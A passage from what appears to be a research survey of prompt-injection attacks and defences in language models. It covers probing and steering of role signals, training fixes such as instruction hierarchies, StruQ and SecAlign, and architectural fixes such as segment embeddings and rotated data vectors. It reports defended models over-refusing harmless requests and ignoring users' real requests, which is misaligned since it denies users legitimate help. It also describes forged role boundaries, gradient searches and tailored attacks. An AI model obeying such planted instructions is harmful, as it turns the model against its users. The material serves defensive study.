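A signal that a probe can read may also have no influence on the model's decision. Yu and colleagues tested this by editing the network's states while it ran. They found the direction that separates orders from material, then took pairs of requests, one for the weather and one for a calculation, and copied only the component along that direction from one run into the other. In layers 8 to 16 of Qwen-2.5-7B, where the probe could already read the role, this never changed which tool the model chose. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. However, both requests in each pair were genuine orders, so a direction that can switch the choice between them probably carries more than role.

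The same kind of direction was of little use against real attacks. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Llama-3.1-8B followed 32.5% of the planted instructions, and subtracting the role direction lowered this only to 31.6%. Using a different direction, which Yu and colleagues computed from the difference between successful and unsuccessful attacks, lowered it to 19.5%.

The most direct check on the role-confusion account is *CounterSteer* (2026), by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft. It applied Ye and colleagues' measure to gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, then steered both models by adding or subtracting a direction in their internal states to see whether their behaviour changed. The account held up on gpt-oss-20b, where successful attacks had higher user scores than unsuccessful ones at all twelve layers examined, and steering along the user–tool direction alone changed the success rate. On Qwen3-30B, the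 user score didn't predict success, and steering of the same strength along that direction had no effect. Steering along another direction, fitted to whether the model had followed the planted order, did have an effect on that model.

Ye and colleagues included Qwen3-30B in their table of scores, but they ran every test that linked the probes to behaviour on gpt-oss-20b. The link is therefore well supported for gpt-oss-20b and doubtful for Qwen3-30B. Even on gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich found that the planted order looked more like tool text than the genuine record next to it did in 96% of samples. To succeed, an injection may only have to look slightly more like the user's text than failed injections do, without fully passing for it.

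Russinovich also gives an example of a signal that a probe can read but that apparently reflects the model's decision without contributing to it. One direction cleanly separated successful from unsuccessful attacks on new cases, but steering along it left the success rate unchanged at 30%.

The evidence is also limited by the choice of models and method. The four models in the table have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies can probe Claude, GPT or Gemini. Linear probes find only what lies along a straight direction. Ye and colleagues found that every model they tried separated user from assistant text well by this measure, but few separated reasoning as well. The figures of 85%, 83% and 85% come from gpt-oss-20b, which they report was unusually good at separating all the roles.

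### Why both cues can have large effects

A large effect of style is compatible with the large effect that reserved tokens had on three of the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested, because the two studies varied different things. Ye and colleagues kept the genuine markers in place and compared texts that sounded different, while Zhan and colleagues kept the words the same and changed only the encoding of a forged boundary.

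A toy calculation makes this easier to see. A linear probe adds things up, so if the marker and the style each push the network's state some distance towards "user" or "tool", the probe's verdict depends on the sum of the two pushes. Let a tool marker count for −2, a user marker for +2 and a strong user style for +4. With only the two roles to choose from, the user score for a sum $x$ is

$$P(\text{user}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

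| Text | Markers | Sum | User score |
|---|---|---|---|
| neutral | tool | −2 | 12% |
| neutral | user | +2 | 88% |
| user style | tool | −2 + 4 = 2 | 88% |
| user style | none | 4 | 98% |
| user style | user | 2 + 4 = 6 | 99.8% |

The numbers are invented, but they are close to gpt-oss-20b's real scores for user-style text, which were 88% inside tool markers and 99.7% inside user markers. In this example, the markers identify the role of neutral text quite well, and style overrides them only when it strongly suggests a different role.

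If an attacker forges the end of the tool's message and the start of a user's, and the model responds to this boundary as it would to a real one, the marker's contribution goes from −2 to +2. For text in a strong user style, the score rises only from 88% to 99.8%. For text with only a hint of user style, worth +1, it rises from 27% to 95%. The forged boundary adds 4 to the sum in both cases, but it would raise the score much more for a bland order than for one that already sounds like the user, because the latter's score is already high.

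Markers spelled out in ordinary tokens fit the same scheme because they are claims about who is speaking, like the borrowed message headers in Ye and colleagues' agent test. Such claims raise the user score without any reserved token, though their effect seems to vary by model. They accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and much less of it on Llama-3.1-8B.

*Nameless Tokenization* (2026), a paper about a defence against forged markers, also suggests that marker and style contribute separately. In one test, the system message told the model to treat the user's message as data. The effect of this instruction varied by model. In some cases, the model ignored an order in plain text but followed one in a forged turn. In those cases, the forgery stopped working once the software removed the reserved token.

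A simple sum of the style and marker effects can't fully explain these results. Switching from user to tool markers lowered gpt-oss-120b's user score for user-style text only from 88% to 85%. Markers must have a larger effect on neutral text, because Ye and colleagues kept only probes that could tell them apart there. A strong style may weaken the markers' effect rather than just outweigh it. Alternatively, most individual tokens may score too firmly on one side for the markers to shift them, which the average would hide. The sum also describes only the probe's score, whereas Zhan and colleagues measured the models' behaviour. Reserved tokens might affect behaviour independently of the signal the probe reads.

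### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Researchers could settle much of this by varying both cues in the same attack, because the results would differ depending on which of the main accounts is right. They would write the planted order in two styles, one like a user's and one neutral. They would test each style with no forged boundary, with a boundary spelled out in ordinary tokens, and with a boundary in reserved tokens, using Zhan and colleagues' method to keep the text and the number of tokens equal. For each of the six combinations, they would record the order's user score and how often the model obeyed it.

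| Account | User score | Obedience |
|---|---|---|
| Markers and style feed one shared signal | Both cues raise it | Depends on the score, whichever cue raised it |
| Style settles the role | Style raises it, while the encoding of the boundary makes little difference | Follows the style |
| Markers also work by a separate route | Style raises it more than reserved tokens do | Reserved tokens raise it even where the score is the same |

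Zhan and colleagues' results count against the second account as a description of behaviour, at least on the three models with large gaps. Choosing between the other two would require an intervention. Researchers could take runs in which a reserved boundary had made the model obey, reset the order's component along the user–tool direction to its value without the forgery, and let the model continue. The marker would have been working through the shared signal if the model no longer obeyed, and through another route if it still did.

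It would also be worth training a probe on every combination of style and marker, so that it would have to ignore style to do well. Success would mean that the network retains the true source of a passage alongside a representation of the apparent speaker, and developers could then try to make the model rely on the true source. Failure would support Ye and colleagues' bleaker reading, that this information is lost or at least hard to recover.

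The experiment should include both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, since steering along the user–tool direction changed the behaviour of only one of them. The answer may well differ between them. If so, a defence that corrects the user score could protect one model but not the other, even though a probe detects the same confusion in both.

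## The case for training models to respect roles

Zhan and colleagues compared base models with assistants and found that reserved markers get most of their influence from post-training. Developers who favour a training fix find this encouraging, because if ordinary dialogues can teach a model that a certain token starts a new turn, better examples and rewards should be able to teach it how much weight to give that turn. Such training does not change the network's architecture or make the model more expensive to run. Some of it already happens by accident. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that modern training data consists largely of conversations with roles, in which the assistant nearly always follows the system message.

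### Training a ranking of instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges. To fix this, they ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the higher-ranked message in a conflict. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but refuse if the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar.

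To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, the researchers had a language model write requests with several parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish. They split each request and put the pieces at different ranks, so that "write a poem" might be in the system message and "use Spanish" in the user message. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

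To create training examples with conflicting instructions, the researchers had a language model write system messages containing rules, and then user messages that tried to break them. The target was usually the answer the model would have given without seeing the conflicting instruction, or a refusal if there was no sensible way to proceed. For tasks such as translation, where the model should not follow any instructions in the source text, the researchers generated targets by adding a temporary system message that told the model to treat such instructions as part of the text. They discarded the cases where the model obeyed the text anyway, and trained on the rest without the temporary message. Askell and colleagues had used this technique, called context distillation, to train a prompt's effects into a model.

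Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the training data left out, including instructions planted in the output of tools other than a web browser. General ability hardly changed, but the trained model refused more harmless requests that the researchers had designed to look like attacks. Writing the ranking into the system message without any training worked much less well.

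OpenAI's later method replaces fixed target answers with rewards. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking as a procedure that starts with the set $\mathcal{B}_0$ of all possible responses and goes through the roles from the highest to the lowest. If $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of responses that role $i$ would accept, then

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if some response is in both sets} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

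Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN. The model can then give any response that doesn't contain the PIN. If the user asks for Spanish, the response must also be in Spanish. If a web page then includes an instruction to reveal the PIN, the instruction has no effect, because none of the allowed responses contain the PIN.

Read literally, this rule also allows a model to follow any planted instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one. For example, an instruction in a web page to link to another site doesn't conflict with a request for a summary, because one reply can do both. Wallace and colleagues treated that kind of instruction as an attack. The rule covers only conflicts, so it doesn't determine which unrelated instructions in a web page the model should follow.

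In training, each task has a simple rule from a high-ranking role, such as a banned word or a required format, and a short program that checks whether a response obeys it. An attacking model gets several tries at writing a lower-ranked message that makes GPT-5-Mini break the rule. GPT-5-Mini then answers the final message several times, and training reinforces the answers that pass the check. The attacks get harder as GPT-5-Mini improves because the attacker tests its messages on the latest version. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would reflect a mistake about rank rather than a lack of skill.

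A model can score well on robustness by refusing often. The researchers therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. Without these requests, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score in safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

With all the tasks included, average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness on a fixed internal set of prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. The model's chat quality fell somewhat, and it won 66% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model instead of 71%.

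### Teaching the model that data gives no orders

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler scheme two months before the instruction hierarchy. It has only two ranks, one for the developer's instruction and one for data, and the model should never obey anything in the data. Reserved tokens mark the two parts, and a filter deletes any text in the data that spells those tokens. The method then fine-tunes a base model on ordinary instructions and answers, with an unrelated instruction added to the data in up to half of the examples. The target answer never follows the added instruction.

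The table shows attack success rates in percent for two models, each with ordinary instruction training and with StruQ.

| Attack | Llama-7B, ordinary | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful handwritten attack | 96 | 1 | 96 | 2 |
| Attacks that a language model refines | 97 | 9 | 100 | 36 |
| Search using the network's own gradients | 97 | 58 | 99 | 56 |

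The handwritten attacks included imitation markers made of ordinary tokens, some chosen because their vectors were close to those of the original words. None of these imitations worked more than 1% of the time. Training can therefore make a model less sensitive to near-copies of its markers, though this test covered only nine variants, while Zhan and colleagues tried a hundred or more on each model.

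StruQ's weakness against automated search led to SecAlign. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace the problem to StruQ's objective, $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$, which raises the probability of the right answer $y_w$ to an input $x$. The number of possible answers is so large that this has little effect on the probability of any particular wrong one. SecAlign also trains on a wrong answer, $y_l$, which is the response to the planted instruction. Each example consists of an input and this pair of answers. If training has so far multiplied the probability of the right answer by $r_w$ and that of the wrong one by $r_l$, the loss to be minimized is

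$$\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, set to 0.1. At the start both factors are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the right answer becomes twice as likely and the wrong one a thousand times less likely, the loss falls to 0.38. Most of that fall comes from the wrong answer, which StruQ's objective doesn't mention.

Without either defense, the strongest automated attacks succeeded 89% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 97% of the time on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. StruQ lowered these rates to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign lowered them to 1% and 8%. SecAlign requires no hand labeling because the wrong answers it trains on come from the same dataset as the right ones.

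Researchers have since extended preference training to instruction hierarchies with more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses more than four levels and combines SecAlign's preference pairs, StruQ's markers, and role embeddings, which change the model's input. It also cites tests in which open models did about half as well on conflicting instructions as on compatible ones, and deployed models deferred to someone who claimed expertise.

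### What models learn instead of roles

In most of this training data, the planted instruction is in the low-ranked text, so a model could do well by recognizing what attacks look like, without paying attention to where they are. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, using a version of GPT-3.5 that they had trained on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests. The researchers then added a sentence telling it to ignore its constraints, either in the user's message or in the system message, where the developer has the right to put it.

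The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After training, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%, so by this measure training had made the model less sensitive to roles.

To study the problem without attacks in the training data, Wang and colleagues built about 2,300 harmless examples. Each had a task in the system message and a user message that could be read as either material for the task or a separate request. For example, if the task is to classify questions as asking for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?", the right response is "Hypothetical". The team fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these examples, then tested it on attacks unlike anything it had seen, mostly attempts to extract a secret or make a password checker grant access.

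The model resisted many more attacks than before, but some of its failures were odd. It would ignore its password task if the user asked for a grammar check, a kind of task that had appeared in system messages during training. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's responses stayed largely the same. It had learned which types of task to obey, regardless of who set them. Adding training examples with the contents swapped helped a great deal.

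That exposed another shortcut: the model was treating whatever came first as the system's instruction and everything later as roughly equal. Real system messages often begin with general remarks before the task. In one test, the model resisted every attack when the task came first, but fewer than half when a few such remarks preceded it. Meaningless filler tokens had a similar effect, so the content of the remarks wasn't the cause. Changing only the position numbers, which the network uses to track each token's place, also had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, where text's system score fell as it moved away from the start.

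Adding more examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expected new shortcuts to keep appearing as long as the format gave the model only a weak signal of who was speaking, so they strengthened the signal. If the last system token has position number $k$, the first user token normally gets $k+1$. They gave it $k+1+d$ instead and fine-tuned the model with that gap in place. With $k=8$ and $d=512$, the user's text starts at position 521 instead of 9, and the order within each part doesn't change.

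The table gives the percentage of attacks that Llama resisted. The middle three columns use the same 2,300 examples, and the last column adds the swapped examples without the position gap.

| Attack set | Before training | Ordinary training | Also training the markers' vectors | With the position gap | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10 | 90 | 93 | 85 | 94 |
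| Gandalf, ignore | 0 | 86 | 89 | 94 | 94 |
| TensorTrust, extraction | 4 | 33 | 35 | 62 | 96 |
| TensorTrust, hijacking | 4 | 33 | 32 | 37 | 72 |

The gap helped on three of the four sets, while training the markers' vectors had very little effect. On Google's Gemma-2-9b, the gap raised resistance to extraction from 70% to 92% and to hijacking from 37% to 50%. Resistance on the other two sets was already at or near 100%. Swapped examples helped Llama more than the gap did, so better data was more effective against the task-type shortcut. The gap was most useful against the position shortcut. When general remarks came before the task, combining the gap with swapped examples beat ordinary training on every attack set. The gap lowered accuracy on ordinary password checks slightly, from 98% to 97% or 96%, depending on its size.

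The gap may have worked better than role markers because it changes the position number of every token after it, whereas a marker is only a few tokens at a boundary. The experiments covered only two roles, small models and fixed sets of attacks.

SecAlign also had a position shortcut. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, and the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed when there was no attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's conversation, that was often the user's real request, and the model would reply with an empty message.

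Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning of the data. When the model was trained on its own answers, this change alone raised task completion from 15.5% to 84.5%. Training on the model's own answers also worked better than training on GPT-5's, with an attack success rate on InjecAgent of 0.5% instead of 28.5%. The finished model completed more AgentDojo tasks than the original Llama, but the researchers can't fully explain this, and it didn't happen with the three other models they tested on AgentDojo.

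Some evidence suggests that Meta-SecAlign taught the model more than a new rule about position. Planted instructions scattered through news articles succeeded 52.9% of the time against the original model and never against the trained one. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, the trained model did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original.

In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the older training methods by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. The table shows the percentage of the time models refused each question on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

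| Model | Defensive training | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | none | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | none | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 |

Li and colleagues also report that words common in attacks trigger false refusals, and that defensive training harms performance on unfamiliar topics. The evidence for these claims is weaker. The large effects of trigger words, up to 49 points, occurred in separate filter programs. The trained models' refusal rates were at most 12 points above the original model's, and SecAlign's Mistral refused none of the prompts. Nearly all the accuracy figures for unfamiliar topics are averages from the two-question test, so they may reflect the position effect again.

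These shortcuts are flaws in particular datasets. Meta-SecAlign shows that developers can repair one after finding it, but tests that only count blocked attacks won't reveal it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 tends to ignore genuine system messages that directly follow a tool result, which suggests that current training can still produce something similar.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Researchers usually test a new defence on existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence first. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against each of twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of these tailored attacks succeeded. The twelve included StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, as well as two defences that only add reminders or labels to the prompt. Against those two, attack success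 rates rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's standard attacks to more than 95% with the tailored ones.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave their attackers large computing budgets, arguing that a defence that fails after a few days of computing doesn't offer real security. Their figures describe what a determined attacker can achieve, and they warn against using them to rank the defences. Meta-SecAlign's own tests also found that a stronger attack often succeeded. Against its 70-billion-parameter model, every fixed attack succeeded 4% of the time or less, but a gradient-based search succeeded 47.1% of the time, down from 98.1% without the defence. Chen and colleagues say the problem isn't solved, and point to two successors, SecPO and SecOPD, designed to resist stronger attacks.

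Low success rates for one kind of attack also don't guarantee low rates for another. In the Meta-SecAlign comparison, planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo, but 52.6% of the time on SEP, which adds an extra instruction to the data in a simple text task. Gemini 3 Pro's figures were 2.3% and 74.6%. Companies may have trained these models more to avoid harmful actions than to identify where an instruction came from.

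System cards for new models now regularly report such tests. According to VentureBeat's coverage of the Claude Opus 4.6 card, persistent attackers got through more than half the time. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the June card for Claude Fable 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan, and that Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools, where the user can't anticipate them.

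### What a low rate means over many tries

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed to reach 63% to about a thousand.

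The meaning of a published percentage therefore depends on what it measures. If Fable 5's 0.41% is a rate per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time, compared with 99% for Opus 4.8. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, it already accounts for repetition, and the result is far better.

Guo and colleagues report both kinds of rate. They paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and offered bounties for success. The attackers refined their attempts as they went. The table compares the formula's prediction with what happened.

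| Model | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Predicted success per task | Actual success per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 39% | 36.2% |
| After hierarchy training | 52 | 0.4% | 19% | 11.7% |
| After training, with a second check on the output | 43 | 0.2% | 8% | 7.1% |

The formula is roughly right but somewhat too pessimistic, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others and the successes cluster on those tasks. Even so, a model that resisted 99.6% of attempts was successfully attacked on more than a tenth of the tasks. Real attempts can also be more dangerous than independent ones, because an attacker can learn from earlier attempts. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate rose gradually.

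Supporters of training can point out that the rates are falling. Hierarchy training cut the human attackers' success per task by two thirds, even though they tried harder, and every such drop makes attacks take more effort. Employees also pay forged invoices and open malicious attachments, but companies still let them read email. People do have one advantage over models, though, because colleagues differ from one another and may grow suspicious after a few strange messages. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so an attacker can practise on one copy in private and then use whatever works on all the others.

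Their best argument is that many tasks, such as installing a program from its manual, require an assistant to follow instructions in documents. Wallace and colleagues noted that a model could avoid prompt injection by never following lower-ranked instructions, but would then be much less useful. In their first version, they nevertheless trained the model to ignore every instruction on a web page, even though they thought it should follow some, such as a link reading "Click here" for the score of a basketball game. Labeling a whole page or manual as data doesn't distinguish the instructions the model should follow from those it should ignore.

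## The case for building roles into the model's architecture

A developer often knows in advance that a piece of text is only material to process. An assistant that summarizes emails, for example, never needs to follow instructions in them. The chat template passes on very little of what the software knows about a text's source. A few marker tokens around a 5,000-word email mark its source, but the words between them enter the network as the same vectors they would have had in the user's own request. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, argue that this signal probably fades over a long text, such as a novel, and that attackers can copy the markers. Supporters of an architectural fix would attach the source to every token, in a form that no text can imitate. Wang and colleagues took a small step in this direction by adding a gap in the position numbers.

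### Marking every word

An early version of the idea needed no change to the model. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft (2024) altered the untrusted text and explained the alteration in the system message. They tried three methods. Delimiting puts symbols around the document. Datamarking replaces every space in it with a character such as a caret. Encoding rewrites the whole document in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model then has to decode it.

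Researchers tested three defences, delimiters, datamarking and encoding, on 1,000 synthetic documents that each contained an order to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents with no defence, it obeyed the order more than half the time. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking lowered it to 3.1%, and encoding lowered it to zero. Datamarking did no measurable harm to performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 much worse at its tasks because it decoded the text badly, but GPT-4 could still do them.

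Hines and colleagues point out ways around each method. An attacker who knows the delimiters can type them, and an instruction without spaces escapes simple datamarking. With some reversible encodings, an attacker can write gibberish that the defence turns into a plain instruction. The researchers recommend a fresh random mark for every request. If the mark is five characters drawn from a set of 30, an attacker has one chance in 24.3 million of guessing it.

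A model can still ignore a secret mark, however, and Nasr and colleagues' tailored attacks nearly always got past the two defences that relied on labels or reminders in the prompt. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of spotlighting that inserts a control token every eight characters, and finds that it helps mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection. If so, spotlighting may not be working as a label, and an attacker could look for trigger phrases that still work when broken up.

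Hines and colleagues compare the problem to in-band signalling in early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as the conversation. Callers who could imitate the tones made free long-distance calls until the companies moved the signals to a separate network. A language model would similarly need to receive commands by a route that data can't use, but Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to build one into current architectures.

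### Adding a role to each token's vector

Wu and colleagues proposed a partial substitute. Alongside the model's table of token vectors, they added a second, very small one with a vector for each role, and summed the two vectors for every token:

$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $h_m$ is its role, numbered 0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's own output. The software sets $h_m$ from its record of where the text came from, so an outsider can't change it by what they write in an email. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the new table contains only 16,384 numbers. The technique, called instructional segment embedding, is based on one in BERT, an older language model that used such vectors to mark which of two passages a token belonged to.

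The model has to learn to use the role vectors through training. Wu and colleagues trained them together with the rest of the model, first on ordinary instructions and answers. Averaged across four kinds of fixed attack, Llama-2-13B resisted 50.6% of attacks with reserved-token delimiters alone and 66.4% with segment embeddings as well. Resistance rose most, from 7% to 40%, against attacks that include a fake answer to the user's request before giving a new order.

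Segment embeddings helped less when the training data contained planted instructions. Delimiters alone then stopped 99.2% of attacks like those in training, leaving little room for improvement. When attacks appeared at both the start and end of the data, a placement absent from the training examples, segment embeddings raised resistance from 82.9% to 90.3%. General chat quality barely changed in either case. Wu and colleagues used only single-turn conversations and acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against adaptive attacks. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) later compared segment embeddings with a method based on better training data, which blocked at least 7.4 percentage points more harmful requests disguised by jailbreak techniques.

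### Rotating the data

Another option is to give every token two unrelated vectors, one for use in instructions and one for use in data. For gpt-oss, the second table would hold about 579 million numbers, and the model would need a great deal of text with roles marked to learn them. Zhan and colleagues also mention a scheme that uses incompatible sets of tokens for the two roles. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, found a cheaper way to get two vectors per token. They keep the existing table and rotate a token's vector by 90 degrees whenever the token is part of the data. The rotation takes the vector's entries two at a time and changes every pair in the same way:

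$$(a, b) \mapsto (-b, a)$$

An example with made-up two-number vectors shows the effect. Suppose "send" is (3, 1) and "report" is (2, −1) when they appear in instructions. As data, they are rotated 90 degrees to (−1, 3) and (1, 2). Subtracting the second number from the first then gives a positive result for the instruction versions (2 and 3) and a negative one for the data versions (−4 and −1). With only two dimensions, a third word could easily spoil this, for example one whose ordinary vector is (−1, 3), the same as "send" in its data form. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and their token vectors tend to be concentrated in a part of that space, which leaves room for the rotated copies.

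Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six base models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They included no planted instructions, so that any improvement would come from the design. They trained each model in three versions: one with reserved tokens and an explanatory system message, one with segment embeddings, and one with the rotation.

To compare them, they used SEP, a measure that Zverev had introduced with others in an earlier paper. Each of its 9,160 examples has a task, some data and a probe, which is an extra instruction with a telltale answer. A probe might ask for the capital of France, for instance, and "Paris" in the response would then show that the model had followed it. The model sees every probe once in the instructions, where it should follow it, and once in the data, where it shouldn't. If $w_i$ is the telltale answer and $y_i^I$ and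 $y_i^D$ are the two responses, the scores for utility and separation are

$$U = \frac{\#\{w_i \in y_i^I\}}{n}, \qquad S = \frac{\#\{w_i \in y_i^I \text{ and } w_i \notin y_i^D\}}{\#\{w_i \in y_i^I\}}$$

Suppose a model follows 600 of 1,000 probes when they appear in the instructions, and still follows 150 of those 600 when they appear in the data instead. Its utility is 60% and its separation is 75%. Separation counts only the probes that the model follows in the instructions, so it is hard to interpret without the utility score. The table gives both scores, in percent, for four of the models.

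| Model | Separation, reserved tokens | Separation, segment embeddings | Separation, rotation | Utility, reserved tokens | Utility, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 | 58.9 | 66.3 |

The rotation also improved separation on the other two models, but it lowered their utility. Mistral 7B had the largest separation gain, 44.1 points, while its utility fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute that drop to a brittle measure, since Mistral's general chat quality did not fall similarly. Llama 3.1 8B lost 7 points of utility and about 3 points of chat quality. On all six models, the version with segment embeddings scored highest for chat quality, 1 to 8 points above the rotation.

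The rotation made fixed attacks less successful on average, but many still worked. On one set of planted orders, the average success rate across models fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. The rate fell from 47% to 8% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 43% to 41% on Llama 3.1 8B. The Qwen3 drop is uncertain because results without the rotation varied enormously from run to run.

Experiments on Llama 3.1 8B suggest why rotation works better than adding segment embeddings. With either method, a linear probe could identify a token's role perfectly at the input. In later layers, its accuracy with segment embeddings dropped to about the level of a model with reserved tokens alone, but it stayed higher with rotation. Zverev and colleagues also checked that the model uses this difference. When they left the tokens of planted instructions unrotated and changed nothing else, the model followed almost twice as many of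 those instructions.

### Repeating the signal at every layer

If the label fades on the way through the network, the designers can add it again. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, do this at every layer. Let $x_{ij}$ be the state of token $i$ on entering layer $j$, and let $k_i$ be the token's rank. The layer receives

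$$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$$

where $S_j$ is a small table learned for that layer alone. Developers made a similar change to position numbers years ago, when they moved them from the input into the attention mechanism of every layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, three ranks and one more table after the last layer, the method adds about 400,000 numbers, or 0.005% of the model.

Kariyappa and Suh compared this with reserved-token markers and segment embeddings on three base models. They trained each combination on planted instructions twice, once towards fixed target answers, as in StruQ, and once with pairs of right and wrong answers, as in SecAlign. Against handwritten attacks, all three kinds of label cut the success rate to 1% or less. They differed when the attacker used the network's gradients to search for a prefix that would make the model print "hacked!". The table shows attack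 success rates in percent.

| Model | Training | Markers | Segment embeddings | Signal at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | target answers | 38 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | answer pairs | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | target answers | 88 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | answer pairs | 32 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | target answers | 77 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | answer pairs | 13 | 4 | 2.8 |

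The repeated signal did best in every row, though its lead in the last row was small. Segment embeddings did worse than plain markers on the smallest model. The two kinds of training aren't directly comparable, because the search ran for 50 steps against models trained on target answers and 200 against the others. A longer search might do better against all of them. Chat quality stayed about the same in most cases but fell by 4.2% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on target answers, and some models followed fewer legitimate probes on SEP.

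DRIP, a 2025 defence cited in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026), also combines training ("de-instruction training") with a change to the network ("residual fusion").

### Larger models and longer tasks

These experiments used fairly small models and single-turn tasks, but the danger is greatest for agents that work through many steps. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) applied the rotation to gpt-oss-20b. The model still answered single questions about as well as before. But when the prompt included five worked examples, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test, fell from 68.3% to 52.1%. It usually failed to produce usable tool calls, so it completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks and almost none on three other agent tests.

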